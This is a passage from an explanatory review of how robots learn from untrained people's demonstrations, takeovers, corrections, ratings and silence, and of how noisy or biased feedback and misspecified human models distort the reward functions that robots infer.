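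The researchers then discarded the failures and trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. Given 20 seconds, the robot succeeded in about 48% of attempts after learning from these novices and 62% after learning from the experts, who included the paper's first author. With a policy that observed the scene differently, the figures were about 56% and 70%. Since both groups' demonstrations were equal in number and all successful, the difference must lie in how people did the task. Skill may not be the only reason. The novice demonstrations came from six people and the expert ones from four, so the novice set may also have mixed more personal styles.

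Other novices saw the hand as a few coloured points, with the thumb and index finger highlighted. They succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 for those who saw the normal hand. Yet their demonstrations produced the least successful novice policy (46.3%) when the robot observed the whole scene as a cloud of points. They produced the most successful one (57.3%), by a narrow margin, when the robot received only the positions of the hand's points and of two points on the mug. The robot never received the colours, so the highlighting could affect only the people. One possible reason for the difference is that the policy using the whole scene may have lacked the cues that had guided these novices, as with the half-read magazine.

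Collecting more examples doesn't reliably solve this. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) trained three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks and found that success sometimes fell as the number of demonstrations grew. It attributes this to the more varied movements in larger collections, which don't necessarily help.

Another approach is to remove poor demonstrations before training. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how their movement divides into slow and fast components, without expert labels or a trial policy. The researchers tested the metric on demonstrations from both experts and lay users. But a score based on motion can't detect when someone smoothly and confidently puts an item in the wrong basket.

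Differences between teachers may matter less when the robot is learning to recognise objects. In *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, 40 people taught a wheeled robot about objects in a total of 200 sessions. Their teaching styles varied widely, and experts taught differently from non-experts, but style had no effect on the robot's performance.

### What a takeover says about the moments before it

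Corrections can show a robot how to recover from mistakes, which careful demonstrations do not. In a common procedure, a person watches the robot act and takes control when it makes a mistake. She fixes the mistake and hands control back, and the robot then trains on what she did. Her examples therefore begin in situations caused by the robot's own errors.

A robot can also learn from when its owner takes over. If she lets the robot work for a minute and then grabs its wrist, the robot probably did something wrong just before that. Some methods therefore mark the last few actions before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as acceptable, which works only if she reacts promptly.

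Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe the delay with a threshold. Every action has a cost in the supervisor's eyes, and she steps in when the total over a recent stretch of time exceeds her tolerance α:

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(sₜ, aₜ) > α

Suppose the robot starts to tilt a jug, and its next five actions carry penalties of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attentive owner with a tolerance of 3 intervenes after the third action, when the total reaches 4. If she is on the phone and her tolerance is 10, she intervenes after the fifth, when the total reaches 11. A robot that treats only the last two actions as mistakes would then learn that the first three were acceptable, although the tilting began during them. If it treats the last 20 actions as mistakes, it will also learn to avoid the harmless ones from before the tilting.

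A person who takes over late also teaches the robot the wrong skill, showing it how to rescue a jug that is about to spill but not how to keep the jug level. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert, using the same amount of expert data for each length of delay. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

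In their remedy, the supervisor rates afterwards how late she stepped in, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash she could no longer prevent. The program uses the ratings to compare stretches of behaviour. If a tolerant supervisor stepped in during one stretch, and an equally or less tolerant supervisor didn't step in during another, the first stretch must have been worse. The program learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, and trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions.

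On a simulated highway with a human expert supervising, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for one that only imitated the expert's takeovers. When the researchers replaced the expert's answers with rougher labels, the rate rose to 58%. The improvement was much smaller at a simulated intersection (40% against 45%). The highway policy had learned from more than 2,200 interventions, far more than most owners would provide. Even the expert supervisors reacted late without being told to, sometimes because they missed the moment to intervene and sometimes because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

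Even people who take over promptly can act clumsily. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined about 40,000 moments of human intervention and found the actions worse, on average, than those in ordinary demonstrations. The interventions also didn't consistently increase the best total reward the robot could still obtain. This is plausible when a person must suddenly take over a moving arm in an awkward position.

*Q-OIL* also found that the robot eventually settled on different actions from the ones people had used to correct it, and that these actions were at least as good. People can't see the robot's whole policy, so they may correct it in a way that doesn't fit the rest of its behavior. If the robot must copy every correction, it again learns two conflicting actions for the same situation. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as suggestions, which the robot tries and then keeps or drops depending on the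 reward it gets.

The American company Physical Intelligence makes a more favourable assumption about corrections in Recap, a method it published in November 2025. Recap trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections. A second network estimates how well an attempt is going, so the program can label each action as better or worse than expected, much like the advantage in COACH. The program automatically labels actions from a human correction as better than expected. This is reasonable for the skilled remote operators who gave the corrections, but the program would also give that label to the actions of an owner who grabbed the robot in a panic.

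### Corrections by touch and by voice

When the owner pushes the arm without taking over completely, the robot has to work out what she wanted to change. One common approach describes each path by a few features, such as its distance from the vase and its height above the table, and gives each feature a weight in the reward function. After a push, the robot updates the weights by the rule

new weights = old weights + α · (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

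where α is the step size. If she pushes the arm 20 centimetres further from the vase, the robot learns to value that distance more. But an arm with several joints rarely moves in only one direction, and her push may also lift it by 10 centimetres. The rule then raises the weight on height by half as much as the weight on distance, and the robot starts carrying full cups higher than she wants. This error is systematic if the arm always rises when somebody pushes it sideways. One remedy is to update only the feature that the push changed most, which fails when she did want to change two things.

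An owner can correct a robot by speaking, which lets her name what was wrong without touching the robot. Some robots have one network that chooses the next step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and another that turns those words into movement. When the owner says "no, the blue one", her words can replace the first network's instruction. The robot acts on them at once, and the first network can later be trained on the exchange without a new demonstration of how to grasp a cup.

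This only helps if the robot can already do what she asks. "Be gentler" is useless if its second network has never learned to move gently. Speech is also slow. An arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in the second it takes to say "not that one", and by then "that one" may refer to a different object. "Left" may mean her left or the robot's. In the salad experiment, some untrained participants gave directions like these after errors, but they were commenting on recordings, so the robot hadn't moved on by the time they finished.

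### Rating progress instead of quality

If an untrained person's demonstration is messy, the robot could ask which parts moved the task forward. Yu and colleagues tested this by having people rate how complete the task was, from 0 to 100. They compared this progress rating with an ordinary rating of how well the robot was doing, also out of 100.

In one online experiment, two groups of 18 people watched a robot arm make tea. One group rated progress and the other rated quality. The versions of the task included a flawless one, one where the robot put the cup down roughly but still made the tea, and one where it dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. The table gives the average ratings at the last step.

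| Version | Progress | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Cup put down roughly, tea made | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Cup dropped at the start, no tea | 23.4 | 91.0 |

People who scored quality seem to have judged only the latest movement, so they gave the robot 91 for finishing neatly even though there was no tea. Training a robot to maximise those final scores would do little to teach it to hold on to the cup. In a separate online test with 40 people, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or time between the two kinds of rating.

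The passers-by in the lobby then watched replays of their own demonstrations, which paused ten times so that they could rate progress and quality. Their progress ratings varied less from person to person than their quality ratings, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 points compared with 25.5. A final progress rating below 90 correctly identified all six failed attempts. The person who went back to the start gave a lower progress rating at that point, which would let a learning method detect the detour and leave it out.

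Some of this agreement is expected, because everyone knows what an untouched task and a finished one look like, whereas a quality rating of 70 has no fixed meaning. Progress ratings also leave out things an owner may care about. Setting the cup down roughly barely lowered the robot's progress rating, but an owner might mind it more if the cup had been her grandmother's. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the ratings, so they have not shown that doing so would make a robot pour better.

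## Learning when people give little feedback

The passers-by rated their ice-cream demonstrations because the replay stopped ten times for their answers, but an owner at home can ignore her robot for hours. Most laboratory studies can't show how often an owner would give feedback, because their participants came to teach.

### How often people respond

*SAIL* describes a robot arm that Short, Allevato and Thomaz put behind a table in the atrium of a public building, with no staff beside it and no printed instructions. The robot put a yellow block in a red bowl, tipped it out and started again. When somebody approached, it asked for help and explained the two buttons on a touch screen, one for success and one for failure. In six deployments of 45 minutes to an hour each, the robot performed 496 actions. Passers-by labelled 163 of them (33%), or about one every two minutes.

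Most people walked past or stopped for only a few seconds. In the first two sessions, most left after one or two steps of the task. The robot had been asking people to wait if they arrived while it was busy, so the researchers changed it to ask for a label whenever anyone was there. Visitors still left early, often just after the robot had failed, so there might be nobody to judge its next attempt. One visitor walked off without pressing either button, which froze the control program.

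An owner would probably respond less often than this, because the atrium robot was a novelty and asked for each label. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes five months with Cobot, a program in a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and it counted a typed "hug" or "spank" as weaker feedback. Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about 0.05 per action. Sophie's players, who had sat down to train a robot, gave 0.77 rewards per action.

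A few people gave much of Cobot's feedback. Of the 254 users who ever responded, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one responded 594 times. That user liked roll calls, a game in which people in the room sign up to a statement, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose roll calls 99% of the time. For most other users, its choices stayed close to random. Cobot learned about each user separately and combined the results for whoever was present, so the user who responded most did not decide how it treated everyone else. A home robot that pooled all its feedback might serve the most talkative member of the family and learn little about the rest.

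Feedback also declined over the five months, even from two dedicated trainers whose preferences Cobot had learned well. Isbell and colleagues explain that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding good behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. Boredom may have contributed, since these users valued novelty. As a result, Cobot's average reward fell even as it got better at pleasing those two people, which made the average a misleading measure of learning. Sophie's players had given more feedback over time, but they trained for a single session.

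### Judging the last action or suggesting the next

People may help for longer if they can tell the learner what to do. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help a simulated car out of a valley. The car is too weak to climb straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. Ten students could approve or disapprove of its last action, and the other ten could suggest "left" or "right" for the next one. At each step they had about half a second to press a key. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or they got tired.

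The students who made suggestions gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). They also responded at nearly twice the rate, but with ten people in each group, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Each student trained the car only once, so the experiment can't show whether an owner would still make suggestions in the second month.

The suggestions were also about twice as accurate as the judgements, and Bignold and colleagues think timing was a likely reason. The best direction for the car rarely changes from one step to the next, so "left" is usually still good advice when it arrives a step late. But a late "wrong" may be applied to a new action that was right.

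### Which action did she mean?

The delay in feedback matters more when a robot acts faster. The TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained with COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while people's feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. That window lasts 0.6 seconds, so one button press may refer to any of about 18 actions.

The version of TAMER in the same experiment divided each piece of feedback equally among the actions in the window. COACH uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older entries count for less. At every step, the program multiplies the whole record by a decay rate λ, which is slightly below 1, and adds one more action. When feedback arrives, COACH's update applies to everything in the record, and an action k steps behind the newest entry has the weight

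λᵏ

The newest entry in a trace is always the action from six steps (0.198 seconds) ago, because a person could hardly have reacted to anything more recent. The TurtleBot kept two traces, one with a decay rate of 0.95 for feedback of +1 or −1, and one with a decay rate of 0.9999 for feedback of +4. The table shows how much weight an action keeps at each rate.

| Time before the newest entry | Weight at 0.95 | Weight at 0.9999 |
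|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 3 seconds | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 20 seconds | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 minutes | 0.00 | 0.70 |

With a rate of 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 steps, or 0.45 seconds. About 60% of the weight falls on the 18 actions that the person could have meant, and 40% on earlier ones. With 0.9999, the weight takes 6,931 steps to halve, which is nearly four minutes. Because this trace is so long, a single +4 could reinforce the TurtleBot's whole drive to the cylinder, but it also reinforces any wrong turns on the way almost as strongly.

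Some of these errors average out, as when an action happens to come before praise on one occasion and before criticism on another. Other errors are systematic. If the robot always bumps the sofa just before it drops a toy in the basket, and its owner says "good" each time a toy lands, the bump gets credit every time.

The TurtleBot's expert trainer could choose the button that applied feedback to actions far enough in the past, but an untrained user who says "good" doesn't know that choice exists. In the salad experiment, people marked longer stretches of video for successes than for errors, whereas COACH used the same decay rate for +1 and −1. An owner who looks up from her book before speaking may also take longer than 0.8 seconds to respond.

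### What silence means

When nobody responds, COACH leaves the policy as it is. This is cautious, but the robot then learns nothing from most of what it does. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that silence can carry information too. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog has behaved well.

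Their method is called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. It assumes that the trainer first judges whether an action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋. This gives

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)·μ₊ + ε·μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε·μ₊ + (1 − ε)·μ₋

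Suppose an owner misjudges one action in ten, and stays silent about 10% of the actions she likes and 90% of those she dislikes. She will then be silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. The robot puts a magazine in the drawer, with no idea whether that is right, and she says nothing. The probability that the drawer is right falls from 50% to 18%, and a second silence lowers it to about 5%. If she had the opposite habit and spoke up mainly to complain, the first silence would have raised it to 82%. If she were equally likely to stay silent whether she liked an action or not, the robot would learn nothing from her silence.

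An engineer has to give SABL the values of μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, and the wrong values can reverse its interpretation of every silence. I-SABL, a second version, estimates them during training. If the owner has made it clear that bricks belong in the basket, the robot can use her responses to those actions to learn her habits. Suppose she praises it eight times out of ten for putting bricks there and says nothing the three times it leaves them on the sofa. She usually praises right actions and doesn't scold wrong ones, so I-SABL can count her silence about the magazine as a probable "no". In practice, it has to learn her wishes and her habits together. It guesses which actions are right, estimates her habits from that guess, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats this until the guess stops changing.

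Loftin and colleagues tested the methods with an online game in which people taught a virtual dog to chase away rats. They classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of its incorrect ones.

| Responded to | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct and incorrect actions | 93 | 446 |
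| Mainly correct actions | 125 | 59 |
| Mainly incorrect actions | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers were split between two habits, while most of the paid workers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, responded to both kinds of action. The researchers had expected people to be less willing to punish a dog than an object, so they had some workers train a robot, a snake or an arrow instead. Between 83% and 88% of workers responded to both kinds of action, whichever of the four they trained. Volunteers and workers may have differed because some volunteers belonged to dog-training groups, or because workers could earn a bonus for a well-trained agent. A robot therefore can't safely treat silence as meaning the same thing from everybody.

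Loftin and colleagues report that SABL and I-SABL learned from less feedback than methods that treated feedback as a numerical reward. But the dog had only 12 situations to learn, and people sat at a screen watching it. At home, the owner may be silent because she is upstairs. If the owner in the first example were out of the room 80% of the time, and the robot couldn't tell when, one silence would lower the probability for the drawer only from 50% to 46%. The robot could learn much more by checking whether she was there. For the atrium robot, Short and colleagues had an observer with a laptop check whether people were there.

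People's feedback habits can also change. Cobot's dedicated trainers responded less once it behaved as they wanted. If an owner praises her new robot generously and then stops because she is satisfied, I-SABL would at first classify her as someone whose silence means "no". It might count her silence as evidence against the behaviour she had just taught, until there was enough silence to change its estimate of her habits.

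### Asking about the most useful case

A robot that gets little feedback can still choose what to ask. KnowNo asks when a command is ambiguous, and the atrium robot chose which movements to ask passers-by about to find out which ones worked. Starting from one expert demonstration of each task, a program made 40 variations by shifting or turning some of the steps at random. It ran them in a simulator and kept the ten that best combined a different movement with the same result, so passers-by only judged variations that had a reasonable chance of working.

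During each step, the robot recorded the effort in its joints, the sounds it made and the motion captured by its camera. It compared these readings with those from earlier steps that people had labelled, and gave each variation two scores, one for how closely it resembled the successes and one for how closely it resembled the failures. This way, one label could improve the robot's predictions for many unlabelled actions.

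The robot prioritized showing visitors the variations whose two scores were closest. If one way of grasping the bowl scored 0.50 for success and 0.05 for failure, and another scored 0.30 and 0.28 (numbers invented for this example), it would try the second. Short and colleagues found that this rule needed fewer labels to separate good movements from bad ones than a rule of trying the least-tested variation. The comparison seems to rest on labels from an expert in the laboratory, so the result may not hold for passers-by.

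The rule can also drive away the people whose help the robot needs. The most informative actions are the ones the robot is least sure of, so it will fail more often, and visitors to the atrium tended to leave after a failure. Of the actions they labelled, visitors marked 42% as failures, compared with 5% for the expert in the laboratory. The robot may have done worse in the atrium, or the visitors may have been stricter.

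Too many questions can also exhaust a willing teacher. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier research in which a stream of questions from a learning machine left people frustrated and bored. Some said they would "turn their brain off". A home robot could ask only those questions whose answers would change what it does, even if it was uncertain about other things.

### Judging skills instead of movements

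A robot can learn from fewer comments if each one covers a larger piece of behaviour. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes SEED, a method that gives a robot arm ready-made skills such as picking, placing and pushing. The robot learns which skill to use next and where to use it. One skill typically takes about 100 small movements, so a person gives ten judgements on a ten-skill job instead of about 1,000.

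Credit assignment also becomes easier. If each small movement lasted 33 milliseconds, as on the TurtleBot, a skill would take 3.3 seconds, and a comment that came 0.8 seconds late would usually still refer to the right skill. With SEED, a person judges each choice before the arm moves. The system marks its next choice on a camera image, for example with a dot where it would grasp a broom, and the person presses a key for good or bad. The arm carries out only the choices the person approves.

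The researchers trained the arm to sweep a toy into a dustpan, to put a toy in a drawer and close it, and to cook a hot dog. SEED learned all three tasks. With the same amount of feedback, a version of TAMER that needed a judgement of every small movement completed none. In a separate test of picking up the frying pan, SEED succeeded nine times on average within 250 skill choices, while a method that used similar skills without human feedback succeeded once.

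One person trained the robot on each task twice, and the second attempt went much better. Hiranaka and colleagues take this as a sign that trainers quickly learn to give better feedback, which means the results partly reflect the trainer's practice. The simulated tests used feedback from a program, so they show how well SEED can learn from an ideal teacher.

SEED also depends on engineers to write suitable skills. If the placing skill has no setting for force, an owner who says "bad" because the robot puts cups down too hard can only teach it to place fewer cups. SEED needs far fewer judgements than TAMER, but it still needs one at every choice during training, so the owner has to stay in the room.

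### Starting from a pre-trained model

A pre-trained robot needs less feedback because it has already learned much of what an owner would otherwise have to teach, such as what a basket is and how to grip a towel. Pretraining can also teach a robot which differences between behaviours people care about. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) demonstrated this with Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped people find things in a room.

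The participants designed signals for Kuri, such as one to show that it was searching. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement from a library of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements, which allows about 9.6 billion combinations. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so a robot with no prior data on people's tastes would need at least 34 such choices to find somebody's favourite.

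The researchers collected data from 25 people as they browsed the library. Each person tried out the options that looked interesting and ignored the others. A network then learned to place every option on a kind of map, so that two options the same person had tried lay closer together than either did to one she had ignored. For two tried options A and P and an ignored option N, the penalty during training is

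max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance on the map and α is a margin. If the squared distance from A is 4 to P and 3 to N, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 2. It disappears once the squared distance to N is larger than the squared distance to P by at least 1. The network also learns from the reverse case, with two ignored options and one that the person tried.

With this map, the robot could learn the preferences of 42 new people from fewer interactions than with maps that reflected only how the signals looked, sounded or moved. The first group's browsing had made teaching easier for the new group, who still had to rank signals to show what they liked.

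### Will owners still need to teach?

Some evidence supports the view that pretraining will replace teaching by owners. In Figure's test of September 2026, training on video of strangers raised its robot's success rate in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%, without any teaching from the residents. HomeBody found the medicine drawer using images it had saved while exploring, without anyone telling it where to look. People also gave little feedback in the atrium and the chat room, which suggests that a robot that relies on its owner's comments may wait a long time for them.

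People also agree about how to do many chores. Dennler and colleagues chose to study signals partly because users tend to converge on a few effective behaviours in purely functional tasks. If nearly everyone wants towels folded much the same way, a robot can learn to fold them from strangers.

Pretraining can't teach a robot its own household's preferences when households differ. Suppose 70% of families keep the television remote on the table and 30% keep it in a drawer. A robot with no information about its own family should choose the table, and it will be wrong in three homes out of ten. More video from other homes would make the 70% estimate more precise, but the robot would still be wrong in those homes. The cleaning robot that threw away a reporter's leaflet and kept her empty medicine box had the same problem, because people differ on whether a leaflet is rubbish. Figure's test used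 a single standard of tidiness, so it could not detect such disagreements.

A robot can learn some of this information without being taught. If it sees the remote in the drawer every morning, it may infer that the remote belongs there. But observation can mislead it, because a jigsaw that has been on the floor for a week may be there on purpose or because nobody has got round to moving it. The owner could tell the robot which with a single remark.

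The more strongly pretraining favors one answer, the more feedback a robot needs before it changes its behavior. Suppose its training data suggest a 95% chance that the remote belongs on the table, and it treats an owner's remark as nine times as likely to be right as wrong. When she says "in the drawer", the probability of the drawer rises from 5% to 32%. The robot still puts the remote on the table, so her remark seems to have had no effect. A second remark raises the probability to 81%. If the robot had started with both places equally likely, the first remark would have raised it to 90%. Pretraining of this kind saves work for families with common habits, but families with unusual ones have to repeat themselves.

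## What unreliable feedback does to learned behaviour

In the television remote example, the robot had a figure for how often its owner's remarks were right. Most learning robots lack such a figure and use a fixed feedback model, which may not allow for the owner's errors. The effect of those errors is easiest to follow with preference comparisons, because their usual feedback model is one short formula.

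If an owner watches two tidying sessions, A and B, the model gives the probability that she prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two sessions by her own standards. If the sessions are equally good, she picks each half the time, and the larger the gap, the more reliably she picks the better one. The robot works backwards. If she picks A in a share p of her answers, it infers a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

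Suppose session A is tidier than session B by a true gap of 2, so a user picks A 88% of the time. The model accounts for the other 12% as wavering over a close choice, but it doesn't account for pressing the wrong button. If she does that at random in 20% of her answers, the share for A falls to 0.88·0.8 + 0.12·0.2 ≈ 0.73, and the robot infers a gap of about 1. It still learns that A is better, but more answers won't bring the gap back to 2, because she usually means to pick A and so her slips take more choices from A than from B.

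If every gap in inferred reward shrank by half, the robot's behaviour would not change, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy the same. But random slips shrink large gaps more than small ones. A person who slips 20% of the time will pick even a far better session at most 80% of the time, so the inferred gap is at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose the person teaching a robot values each toy put in the basket at 2 and a broken vase at −6. From sessions that differ only by one toy, the robot infers a value of 0.99 per toy. From sessions that differ only in whether the vase breaks, it infers −1.38 for a broken vase. Both estimates have the right sign, but the robot will break a vase to put away two more toys, because it values those toys at 1.98 in total. By the person's own values, this policy is bad because it gains 4 and loses 6.

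A systematic error can reverse which session she prefers. Suppose she makes no random mistakes but gives the robot 3 extra points for looking busy, and it looks busy only in session B, the untidier one. The gap of 2 points in favour of session A becomes 2 − 3 = −1, so she prefers B.

| Owner's answers | How often she picks the tidier session | Gap the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| As the model expects | 88% | 2 |
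| 20% flipped at random | 73% | 1 |
| 3 points extra for looking busy | 27% | −1 |

The chance that the tidier session is ahead by luck is about 3% after ten such answers and practically zero after a hundred. More answers only increase the robot's confidence that the untidy session was better.

### Simulated teachers with built-in faults

Measuring this kind of damage requires knowing what the teacher wanted, which is rarely possible with people. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) replaced the person with a program that had access to the true reward and made mistakes of a chosen kind. This also let them test learning methods quickly. Their version of the formula multiplies the gap by β, which sets how consistent the teacher is. It can also give later moments of a clip more weight than earlier ones. They compared six simulated teachers.

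| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Wavering | Follows the formula with β = 1, so it errs mostly on close choices |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 90% of the weight of the next one |
| Undecided | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are similar |
| Skipping | Doesn't answer if both clips are poor |

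The short-sighted teacher gives the first of 25 steps only 8% as much weight as the last. The people judged in a similar way when they gave the robot 91 points for a neat finish, even though it had made no tea.

Lee and colleagues used these teachers to train two learning methods on four simulated tasks. In two tasks a robot walked, and in the other two a robot arm pressed a button or swept an object into a target. They ran each combination ten times and compared the results with robots trained on the true reward. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, undecided and skipping teachers, but often did badly with the wavering and mistaken ones.

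On the hard task of four-legged walking, the undecided and skipping teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This may be because a perfect teacher gives the same answer whether one clip is slightly better or far better, while an answer of "equal" indicates that the difference is small. At least for these learners, teachers who admitted they couldn't tell which clip was better did less harm than teachers who guessed.

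Even 10% wrong answers can do harm because a robot usually asks about each pair of sessions only once, so it has nothing to average unless it can generalise from other pairs. The owner who slipped 20% of the time still got the sign right because that calculation assumed many answers about the same two sessions. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that neural networks first learn general patterns and then start to fit the individual errors in their data.

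Researchers have since applied B-Pref's teachers to other robot-learning methods. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used a wavering teacher and a mistaken one that flipped 10% or 15% of its answers. The wavering teacher is unreliable only on close choices, but the mistaken one is as likely to get an easy choice wrong as a hard one, so no reward function can explain its answers. In the example of the toys and the vase, if one session has both an extra toy and an intact vase, the robot should infer a gap of about 2.4, the sum of the separate gaps of 0.99 and 1.38. With 20% slips it infers 1.39, so no fixed values for the toy and the vase fit all three comparisons.

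*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same faults, which researchers first programmed for comparisons, to evaluative feedback. Its simulated user rates a single stretch of robot behaviour "good" if the score passes a threshold and "bad" otherwise, and a mistake reverses the rating. The faults can therefore also be used to simulate an owner who rates a robot with two buttons.

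### Where the wrong answers fall

B-Pref's mistaken teacher is equally likely to be wrong about every pair. A person is more likely to confuse two movements that look alike, or to miss a small detail such as a half-hidden ball. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the errors depend on the pair. They trained simulated walking and running robots with Cheng and colleagues' method, which tries to filter out wrong answers. The table gives average scores over five runs for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner.

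| Which answers were wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Those about similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Those the learner was least sure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Those that combined similarity and uncertainty | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Scores often varied by 100 points or more between runs, so the small differences mean little, but the collapse at 40% wrong answers is too large to dismiss. Errors about similar movements aren't always worse than random ones, however. With 40% wrong answers, a simulated walker scored 360 when the errors concerned similar movements and 120 when they were random. Similar movements usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm.

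Errors harmed the runner most where its estimate of the reward was least certain. That is a concern for robots that, like the one in the atrium, ask about the cases they are least sure of. If people also find these cases hard to judge, a robot that asks efficiently in this way will get a disproportionate number of wrong answers.

Li and colleagues also used three vision-language models as teachers. When asked which of two images showed a pole better balanced on a cart, the smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. The learner still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (closer to zero is better). Most of the wrong answers concerned images that looked nearly alike. When the task was to push a ball into a goal with a robot arm, the three models were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and the robot never learned it. Li and colleagues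 tested the larger models only once each, so the exact scores are unreliable. *TREND* (2025), which trained a robot to open a drawer, likewise found that up to 40% of such a model's answers could be wrong.

### What theory says about a wrong feedback model

The owner who favoured busy robots misled her own robot because its model of her feedback left out that bias. No model will include every bias, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a disastrous one. Theorists have studied this question mainly for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers what a person wants from demonstrations of what she does.

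*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. In a household version of the paper's pessimistic example, an owner shows a robot how hard to press a sponge, on a scale from 0 to 1. She wants a light touch but is oddly drawn to settings at or extremely close to 1. The robot's model of her is almost perfect because it correctly predicts her behaviour everywhere else on the scale. But if her only demonstration is at 1, the robot concludes that she wants it to press as hard as possible.

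Hong and colleagues proved that, when actions can vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward function it learns. For any set of demonstrations, the squared error in the reward function can exceed half its largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person would have to depart from the model at exactly the actions the robot recorded.

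Their optimistic result covers more ordinary errors:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D measures how much her behaviour differs from the robot's model of it, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c reflects how quickly her actions become less probable as the robot's estimate of her reward function moves away from the best fit. If D halves, so does the upper limit on the error. Better models of people would then reliably tighten this limit.

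The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive to the person, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, in which going up is best when a reward is low or high but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with data from ten people who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that modelled them as skilled pilots would tend to infer the wrong position. The learner's error shrank as its model became more like the real players. But the researchers thank members of their own laboratory for the demonstrations, so the players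 were probably not untrained users.

A robot can learn the wrong preferences if it treats a biased person as merely inconsistent. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Across their simulations, this wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. At home, an owner might put batteries in the kitchen drawer because she has forgotten the battery box upstairs, and the robot would learn that she prefers the drawer.

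In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) dispute how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions that give tidying +0.01 and −0.01 are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour, while two that give it +1 and +100 are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore count two reward functions as identical if they rank all policies in the same order.

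By this measure, they found that the error isn't guaranteed to be small, even when the robot's model is only very slightly wrong about how a person acts, how much she discounts the future, or what her actions will lead to. A made-up example shows how a small mistake about discounting can grow. Suppose a person can gain 90 points now and lose 100 at the next step. If she values the next step at 0.90 of the present one, the trade is worth 90 − 0.90·100 = 0, and she doesn't care whether she takes it. A robot that assumes 0.91 would value the same trade at −1. If the amounts were 9,000 and 10,000 points, the robot would value the trade at −100, which could outweigh all her ordinary preferences. She would still be indifferent, so the robot couldn't tell from her behaviour how large the two amounts are.

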